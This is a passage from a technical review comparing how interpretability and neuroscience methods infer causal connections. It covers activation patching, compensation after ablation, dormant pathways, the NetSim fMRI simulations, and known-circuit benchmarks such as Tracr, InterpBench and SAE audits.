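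A less demanding approach is to test whether one particular effect survives one particular change. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) measure the effect of replacing a later head's output, first with an earlier head at its clean value and then with the earlier head changed. If the effect is 0.50 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, it survives the change. Ordinary patching of one head at a time does not include the two runs needed for the second measurement.

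For a connection from an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover, the effect changed by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, and the result held in a planned replication on 24 new prompts. Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. They also fixed the Name Mover's output, so the test shows only that later layers used that output in nearly the same way after the earlier head changed. An earlier head can still change a later head's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one S-Inhibition head halved the effects of two heads that favour the wrong name.

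### Compensation after ablation

When researchers remove a component from a model, later components receive different input and respond to it. In 2023, researchers studying the language model Chinchilla found that later layers partly make up for a removed layer, and named this the Hydra effect. More recent studies measure how much of the loss the model recovers and how.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares the measured damage from removing heads with the sum of those heads' original contributions. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, compensation recovered 0.97 logits of the answer's lead. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more to the answer than before. The rest came from heads that normally suppress the answer but now suppressed it less, and from the final rescaling of the residual stream.

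Rescaling can look like repair even when no component has taken over the lost function. Suppose the answer leads by 10 logits, of which one head contributes 2. Removing the head should leave a lead of 8. But if removing it also makes the vector 10% shorter, the final normalization step scales the lead up to 8/0.9, or about 8.9. The measured effect of the ablation is then 1.1, although the head contributed 2.

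A response to damage might also be unrelated to what the missing part does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model by comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to the removed block's computation. The model's compensation depended on the block's content rather than the size of the disturbance. Other models may behave differently, but the same control is easy to run on them.

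*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads that compensate by removing a set of heads and seeing which others become more important. It checks each candidate by holding its output fixed during the ablation and measuring how much further performance falls. In 11 of 12 tests on new data, heads with a higher score tended to repair more of the damage. Such tests are necessary because a weak effect in the intact model does not identify a backup. Of the four backup heads in GPT-2 Small that noising ranked low, three had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present.

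Researchers can also hold all the later components at their original values, which prevents compensation and measures the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 2 logits and the later layers recover 1.2 when it is removed, the direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.8. Someone who plans to delete the head should use the total effect, but the direct effect is the better starting point for learning what the head normally contributes.

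Damage to one part of the brain also changes activity elsewhere, even in regions without a direct connection to it, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei and colleagues (2021) warn that silencing a group of neurons could substantially disrupt the network around it. To study these side effects, they used light to suppress excitatory neurons in monkeys' visual cortex on half the trials of a contrast detection task. A brain can adapt over days or weeks after an injury, but a model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so all of the model's compensation happens within the computation, where researchers can record it.

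### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put a model in a state that no text would produce. Suppose that two neurons' activations always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at 1.41 from the centre, even though each value is normal on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that repeated patching of this kind eventually produces activations outside the natural range, for nearly every shape that the range might have.

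Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common techniques: adding the average difference in activations between two groups of prompts, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping parts of the activations that were identified through training. They note that some published experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. Ablation has the same problem. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting an activation to zero or to its average as a dose of varying size, and some of these doses fall outside the model's normal range.

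A departure from natural activations is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, for example because their weights multiply it by zero. It is harmful if it activates computations that the model would not otherwise have used. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to the training of one swapping method. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy, but the penalty reduces harmless departures as well as harmful ones.

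Neuroscientists limit this problem by stimulating gently. The light pulses in the worm evoked responses about as large as those to natural odours, and the stimulated mouse neurons were no more active than when the mouse saw their preferred image. But even if a neuron's own activity is normal, the combination of activities may be unusual if the neurons that normally fire with it are silent, just as (1, 1) was unusual in the circle example.

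### Patches that work through dormant pathways

Researchers often patch only one direction in the activations, because a whole layer contains too much unrelated information. In 2023, Makelov and co-workers showed that this can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose one activation is 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, but no later layer uses it. Another strongly affects the verb but is 0 on every normal text. Patching either one alone between a plural and a singular sentence has no effect, because the first is unused and the second is 0 in both sentences.

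We now patch the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The plural sentence has activations (1, 0) and the singular one has (−1, 0). Copying only the diagonal part of their difference adds (1, 1) to the singular sentence's activations, giving (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, which makes the verb plural. The patch worked through a pathway that is inactive on normal text, even though the experiment appears to have found where the model represents number. Wu and co-workers disputed how often this happens in practice.

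Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem measurable by planting such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping it between prompts gives the expected answer. When the planted pathways drove neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps on a task about choosing "he" or "she" depended mostly on those pathways. The training rewards the expected answer regardless of which pathway produces it, so it finds a shortcut if one exists.

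Two common distance measures, which score how unusual the edited activations are, did worse than chance at exposing the false successes on the same task, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than genuine ones. A better test reruns the model with each later neuron held within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision is lost. This test worked well when the pathway drove neurons outside their usual range, but often failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

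Liu and Chen partly remedied this in GPT-2 by penalising directions that caused unusual activity in later layers. The share of successes that depended on the planted pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, and the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they excluded the directions that carry the genuine signal, most of the remaining successes were false even with the penalty.

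Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, and none did when Liu and Chen replaced the whole activation vector. The exception came from searches of Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions. About 30% of their successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. The test detects at most 2.6% of planted pathways that keep every neuron in range, so it cannot rule out natural pathways of that kind. Replacing the whole vector is safer when possible, and a trained direction needs a check on the later layers.

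### What a measured effect supports

*Identification of interacting neural populations*, a 2023 review of methods for neural recordings, distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Intervening on a system shows the effects of a cause, because it reveals what happens if someone makes a particular change. But people who study a brain or a model often want to know why the system did what it did when nobody interfered, which is a question about the causes of an effect.

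A patching experiment therefore directly supports only a narrow conclusion, such as that replacing one attention head's output with its output on another prompt lowered a metric by 0.8 on the sentences tested. That result is as certain as the arithmetic behind it, and it is enough for someone who plans to make the same change on similar text, but the effect may differ on other text. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied directions for 50 concepts in four language models and found that their effects depended heavily on context. Adding the same direction could promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another.

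To support a claim about normal operation, researchers need evidence that the component's activity varies this way without intervention, that the effect doesn't depend on unusual activity in later layers, and that the effect persists when other components that normally vary with this one change. The S-Inhibition and Name Mover experiment tested the last of these for one connection. Randi and colleagues' comparison with undisturbed worms suggests another test. AI researchers could use the effects measured by patching to predict how activations vary together on new text, then run the model on that text without intervening and compare the results with the prediction.

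## Tests on systems whose true connections are known

Researchers can also test a method by applying it to a system whose connections they know and counting its mistakes. Neuroscientists mostly use simulated brains for this. AI researchers can build transformers with a known mechanism or train small models on data whose structure they chose.

### Twenty-eight simulated experiments

The best-known test of this kind for fMRI is NetSim. In *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011), Smith and co-workers simulated 28 experiments with different networks, scanning protocols and faults in the data. Each experiment has 50 simulated people, and anyone can download the data from the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page. The first four experiments use networks of 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions, with no added faults.

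Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, describe how the simulator works. Each region receives an input that switches on and off at random, staying on for 2.5 seconds and off for 10 seconds on average. The regions then influence one another according to

d*z*/d*t* = σ*A z* + *C u*.

This is the DCM equation without the terms for inputs that alter connections. The constant σ sets the speed, so one region takes about 50 milliseconds to affect another. The simulator then adds the blood response and noise. A standard scan lasts ten minutes, with one image every three seconds.

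Smith and co-workers chose a neural lag of 50 milliseconds, near the upper end of the realistic range, to give lag-based methods their best chance. But the delay of the blood response varies between regions with a standard deviation of half a second, ten times the lag. If the delays are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two regions' delays has a standard deviation of 0.71 seconds, and the driving region's signal comes first in only 53% of pairs.

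Lag-based methods, including Granger causality, therefore did very poorly. The best methods for finding which regions were connected included partial correlation, versions of it that assume a sparse network, and several Bayes net methods, which search for a graph that explains all the dependencies in the data together. Plain correlation also did quite well, although the networks were far smaller than the 2,000-node ones in which Schmittmann and colleagues found that it failed.

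Finding the direction of a connection was harder. A measure called Patel's tau did best, and could be "reasonably successful". Drawing the regions inaccurately, so that their signals mixed, did the most damage. Smith and co-workers advised great caution with any result based on regions from an anatomical atlas.

### What happened to the best method for direction

Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging*, explain Patel's tau in two steps. The researcher first uses correlations to find which regions are connected. For each connected pair, the researcher then marks the images in which each region's signal is above a threshold and compares two probabilities:

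P(Y active | X active) − P(X active | Y active).

If X drives Y, then Y should be active whenever X is, but Y may also be active for other reasons. The probability that Y is active when X is should then be higher than the probability that X is active when Y is, so a positive difference between the two suggests that X drives Y. Suppose X does drive Y, X is active in 20% of images, and Y is active in all of those and in another 10% of all images. The probabilities are 1 and 0.67, so the method gives the right direction.

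Both probabilities have the same numerator, the share of images in which X and Y are active together. The sign of the difference therefore depends only on which region is active more often, and the method always selects the less active region as the driver. If the scanner misses a random half of Y's active periods, Y appears active in 15% of images, and X and Y appear active together in 10%. The probabilities become 0.50 and 0.67, and the inferred direction reverses although the connection is the same. Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues warn that differences in noise between regions can similarly reverse the results of several newer methods that build on Patel's idea.

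Patel's tau has done less well outside the original tests. Wang and co-workers applied it to the fMRI data from the epileptic rats, in which electrodes had shown that the seizures began in the cortex, and it did no better than chance. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* (2018) reports that Patel's tau detected 42% of true directions in simulated networks that changed over time, while the paper's own method detected 70%.

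The other comparison used the 50-region NetSim network and scored methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one. For example, if two true connections score 0.6 and 0.3 and three absent ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the true connection scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* (Cao, Sandstede and Luo, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.55 for Patel's tau and 0.95 for the method it proposes.

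The rat result is the most informative of the three because it comes from real brains and blood vessels, though from few animals and an unusually violent event. The other two come from developers of competing methods. Researchers also describe the original NetSim result quite differently. Smith and co-workers considered Patel's tau reasonably successful, while Sanchez-Romero and colleagues write that none of the methods tested in NetSim was useful for determining direction.

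### When a simulator favours a method

The method with an AUC of 0.95 fits almost the same equation that NetSim uses to generate neural activity. This is a legitimate way to design a method, but it makes NetSim an easy test. The method can recover connections when its equation is right, but the test doesn't measure how well it would do in a brain that follows a different equation.

Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues likewise trained a classifier on data from the DCM equations and then tested it on NetSim, which uses the same equations. The classifier did at least as well as the other methods. *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity* describes a test of five methods on the four NetSim networks without added faults. All five had the advantage of using the fact that each connection runs in only one direction, which nobody can assume about a brain.

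A simulator can also help a method through details that seem unimportant. NetSim's inputs are on for a fifth of the time, so their distribution is lopsided, with a skewness of 1.5 (a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0). Now take a simple rule that names the more skewed of two signals as the driver. If X is such an input, scaled to have variance 1, and

Y = X + noise,

where the noise is symmetrical and also has variance 1, then Y has a skewness of 0.53 and the rule is right. If X is symmetrical and the noise has the skewness of 1.5, the rule is wrong. The connection from X to Y is identical in the two cases. Real methods use more elaborate rules, but those that rely on skewness all need the inputs to be skewed in a suitable way.

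Sanchez-Romero and colleagues point out that the filter in the original NetSim tests made the signals less skewed, which put methods that rely on skew at a disadvantage. They used a milder filter. The choice of filter affects which method performs best, and the right choice depends on what real signals look like after cleaning.

Results for lag-based methods can reverse with a different simulator. *A systematic framework for functional connectivity measures* (2014) compares 42 methods on 154 network structures, using signals generated by equations for the average activity of groups of neurons. Most methods performed perfectly when connections were strong. As connections weakened, Granger causality and transfer entropy performed best. These signals don't include a slow blood response, which probably explains much of the difference from NetSim.

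*Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* describes a model of the pyloric network, a small circuit in crustaceans whose synapses are known. When the model's activity was irregular, Granger causality correctly found the connection from one neuron type to another. But the natural circuit is rhythmic, and the paper warns that the method's usefulness depends on how regular the activity is.

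### Networks with feedback

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues mainly object that only 2 of NetSim's 28 experiments included feedback loops and that nearly all of its connections were excitatory. Real brains have many feedback loops and inhibitory connections.

Inhibitory feedback is difficult to detect because it can hide a connection completely. Suppose X raises Y with strength 0.5 and Y lowers X with strength 0.5:

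X = −0.5 Y + *e*₁, Y = 0.5 X + *e*₂,

where the two noise terms are independent with equal variance. Solving the equations gives X in proportion to *e*₁ − 0.5*e*₂ and Y in proportion to *e*₂ + 0.5*e*₁. The two contributions to their covariance are 0.5 and −0.5, so X and Y have a correlation of exactly 0 although each influences the other. Any method that begins by looking for correlated pairs would discard this one.

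Sanchez-Romero and colleagues used the NetSim simulator to generate data from 18 small networks with loops, with one image every 1.2 seconds. They combined ten simulated scans for each analysis. Granger causality found most of the connections but often showed one-way connections as two-way. Their two new methods, FASK and Two-Step, did best overall. Both use the skewness or other non-normal features of the signals.

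They then tested these two methods on larger networks based on the wiring of the macaque cortex, which anatomists have mapped by injecting tracers. The table shows how many of the directions each method reported were right, and how many of the true directions it found.

| Network | FASK: right | FASK: found | Two-Step: right | Two-Step: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 regions, 52 connections | 75% | 79% | 52% | 76% |
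| 67 regions, 161 long connections | 95% | 31% | 97% | 85% |
| The same, with inhibition in 9 loops | 91% | 24% | 97% | 77% |
| Whole network, 91 regions, 1,615 connections | 99% | 2% | 82% | 28% |

On the full network, FASK was almost always right when it reported a direction, but it missed nearly all the connections. One reason is that Sanchez-Romero and colleagues had to make the connections very weak, because stronger ones made the simulated activity unstable. They suspect that real brains remain stable with stronger connections. Both methods got more directions wrong on the smallest network, which the researchers think is because its signals were closer to a normal distribution than those of the other networks. Adding inhibition to 9 of the 19 two-way loops cut the share of such loops that Two-Step found from 93% to 50%.

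These are impressive results for such hard networks, but the simulator supplied the skewed inputs that both methods need. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues also tuned every method beforehand on data from the same simulator that differed only in connection strengths. Removing the measurement noise from one network's data made Granger causality less accurate, and the researchers write that the reason is unclear.

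A real scan can provide a little ground truth. When people judge whether words rhyme, the words on the screen influence the brain, but no brain region influences the words. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues therefore included the stimulus as an extra signal when they analyzed a scan from this task. Any connection the analysis found from a region to the stimulus would be an error. This check needs no simulator, but it covers only the connections to and from the stimulus.

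### From a microprocessor to artificial neural networks

Testing methods on an engineered system avoids the question of whether a simulation is realistic, because the system under test is the real one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran three video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. Jonas and Kording treated its transistors as neurons and could record all of them and disable any of them.

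They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that only one of the games needed. Transistors carry out basic operations that aren't specific to any game, and a game fails if it relies on a disabled one. A neuroscientist might have wrongly called one of these transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The researchers also used Granger causality to look for influences between parts of the chip. They concluded that their analyses revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

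The experiment shows that perfect recordings and exact lesions are not enough to explain a system. It is weaker evidence that the same methods fail on brains. A chip runs on a clock and has very different parts from a brain, so some methods may fail on it because their assumptions do not hold there.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial neural networks as a test system closer to the brain. Like biological neurons, artificial neurons add up weighted inputs and respond nonlinearly, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. Lindsay writes that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit and change any of them, so they can't blame a failed explanation on an unrecorded region.

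Neuroscientists have long assumed that a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus matters for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which such selectivity in single units mattered much less than this assumption suggests, and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network has learned, and Lindsay considers this an advantage. Researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, and hand-made test data tend to contain only the simple mechanisms people already expect. Lindsay suggests using a method to form a hypothesis about a trained network, then testing the hypothesis with new experiments on the same network.

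This is a good way to discover that an explanation is wrong, but a less reliable way to confirm one, because the new experiments are usually interventions with the faults described in the last section. For example, a patch that works through a dormant pathway would confirm a false hypothesis. Tests with a known answer can catch such mistakes, so it is best to use both approaches.

Neuroscientists often judge an artificial network as a model of a brain area by how well it reproduces recorded responses. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Han and co-workers tested this method by replacing the brain recordings with the activity of an artificial network whose design they knew, then checking whether the usual comparisons picked out the right design. The results varied considerably and depended heavily on things unrelated to the design, such as which images the networks had been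 shown.

One of these comparisons uses a linear encoding model, which predicts each recorded response as a weighted sum of a candidate network's activations. A perfect score may not identify the right candidate. Suppose the recorded response is *x*₁ + *x*₂. One candidate has units that compute *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the other has units that compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. The first predicts the response with weights of 1 and 1, and the second with weights of 1 and 0. Both predictions are exact for every image, so testing more images would not separate the candidates.

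### Transformers built around a known circuit

AI researchers can go further than Han and co-workers and choose the algorithm a network carries out. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each step of the program becomes an attention head or an MLP, so the true connections are known by construction.

A typical program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An MLP marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't. An attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current letter. For the text "xax", the marks are 1, 0 and 1, and the head outputs 1, 0.5 and 0.67.

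Correlations can give the wrong graph even for this small circuit. In a random text where each letter is independent of the others, the mark on the 100th letter contributes only a hundredth of the average, and its correlation with the head's output there is 1/√100, or 0.10, even though the head gets all its information from the MLP. If the program calculates the same average a second time, in another head of the same layer, the two heads correlate perfectly although neither influences the other. A ranking by correlation then puts the false connection between the heads above the true one from the MLP.

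Patching can give the right answer here, depending on what the researcher patches. Setting all the marks to 0 reduces the head's output to 0, while changing one head's output doesn't affect the other head. But changing only the mark on the 100th letter moves the average by 0.01, so a researcher who patched one token at a time might miss the connection too.

Compiled transformers are unlike trained ones in ways that make them easy to analyse. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program has its own part of the residual stream. InterpBench (2024) tries to make the test more realistic by training transformers to contain a chosen circuit:

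- The designers assign each variable of a program to a component of the transformer.
- During training, they replace a component's activation with its activation on another input, and train the model to give the answer that the program would give if the same variable had changed.
- They also replace the activations of components outside the circuit, and penalise the model if its output changes.

The models in InterpBench keep their planted circuits but have weights and activations more like those of ordinary trained models. One contains a version of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to predict names. Replacing components outside a planted circuit has no effect on the output, but those components can still respond to the text and may correlate with components inside the circuit. This makes InterpBench a promising test for observational methods.

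The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) mostly uses ordinary language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. Since nobody knows the true circuit in these models, the score depends on whether the model still behaves normally when everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated. Forms of attribution patching scored best, along with methods that train a mask to decide which connections to keep.

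The other part tests methods for finding where a model represents a given variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to patch, did best, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. But Liu and Chen found that distributed alignment search will use a planted false pathway, so a high score for swapping may not mean a method has found what the model normally uses.

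### Matching directions that never become active

SAE features can also be tested against known answers. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that squeezes 32 input features into 8 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

*h* = *Wx*, *x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to 0. Each column of *W* is the true direction of one input feature. The model dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well.

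Bal matched each of the 22 true directions to the closest direction in each of two SAEs, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a successful recovery. The SAE that kept 4 features active at a time was well trained by this standard, while the one that kept 13 active was deliberately poor. For each true feature, Bal then gave the toy model inputs containing only that feature, ablated the matching SAE feature and measured the change in the output.

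| SAE | First run: matches that were never active | Rerun: matches that passed 0.90 | Rerun: passing matches that were never active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 2 of 22 (9%) | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Degraded | 17 of 22 (77%) | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

Bal calls the matches that never became active "causally inert", because ablating a feature that is already 0 changes nothing. The paper's abstract presents the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. This is misleading, because the 77% is 17 of all 22 closest matches, whether or not they passed, and the paper names only one of them as having passed. The 17% from the rerun is the better estimate of how often a seemingly good match fails in the degraded SAE.

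Even that number is uncertain, because an average of only 11% of the true directions passed the threshold in the earlier tests of this type of SAE, while 82% did in the rerun. Bal attributes the change to a different computing setup, which caused training to produce different weights. The change is much larger than the variation between random seeds in the earlier tests, so the proportions for the degraded SAE may not be typical of poor SAEs.

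The inert matches in the well-trained SAE arise because the toy model saves space by storing two input features in opposite directions, for example (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The SAE learns one feature with direction (1, 0), which matches both perfectly if one ignores the sign. When the first input feature is present at strength 0.7, the SAE feature has an activation of about 0.7. When the second is present at the same strength, the SAE feature's score is about −0.7, which the SAE sets to 0. A better SAE would match both directions more closely but still respond to only one.

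Checking the sign of the match would therefore have revealed all of these failures without any experiment, and so would recording whether the SAE feature is active when the true feature is present. The audit is a strong argument against relying on matching directions, but it doesn't show that researchers need interventions to detect this particular error.

Ablation and steering also gave different results for these features. Ablating the SAE feature did nothing, but forcing it to a negative value strongly increased the second input feature in the output, with little effect on the others. This shows that the direction is useful for steering. But the SAE never produces negative activations, so the result is only weak evidence of how the feature behaves in normal use.

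Among SAE features that did become active in the well-trained SAE, the closeness of the match was a reasonable guide to how specifically ablation affected the right output, with a correlation of 0.86. In the degraded SAE, where researchers most need such a guide, the correlation was only 0.47. Researchers usually don't know which kind of SAE they have.

Bal tried the same audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and glassblowing. Real models have no list of true directions, so Bal estimated each one from the difference in average activations between eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and lowered the threshold to 0.50. Only seven concepts passed, far too few to estimate how often matches are never active, though one was. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that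 either the SAE or the estimated directions represented the concepts poorly.

### Observation and intervention on the same model

No benchmark appears to compare purely observational connectivity measures with interventions on the same language model when its true circuit is known. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark comes close because it includes information flow routes, a method that measures how much each component contributes to the residual stream during an ordinary run, without intervention. But this method also uses the model's weights, so it draws on far more information than a correlation between activations. Guo and colleagues' comparison of probes and ablations used models whose true mechanisms are unknown.

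The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could compute correlation, partial correlation and patching effects for the same pairs of components in a set of compiled or planted transformers, then calculate an AUC for each measure. They would need to score separately the pairs in which influence is impossible, such as two heads in the same layer. Otherwise a method could get a good score just by using the order of the layers.

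The choice of test model could determine which method scores best, as in NetSim. InterpBench defines a component's role by the effect of replacing its activation, and trains the model until these replacements have the intended effects. Patching methods measure the same effects, so they have much the same advantage that methods based on the DCM equation have in NetSim. Scores that depend on ablating everything outside a circuit also favour methods that look for large ablation effects. Tracr is more neutral in this respect because the program determines the weights, without any patching.

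Planted circuits also lack some complications of learned ones, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. InterpBench's training penalises any effect from outside the circuit, so its models will not have backups unless the designers plant them. A patching method could therefore score perfectly on InterpBench and still underestimate a head's importance in GPT-2 Small, because the rest of the model compensates for its loss.

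Designers could build in these complications, as Liu and Chen did with dormant pathways. They could give a circuit a backup that activates only after damage, store two variables in overlapping directions, or add a component that always varies with the circuit but has no effect.
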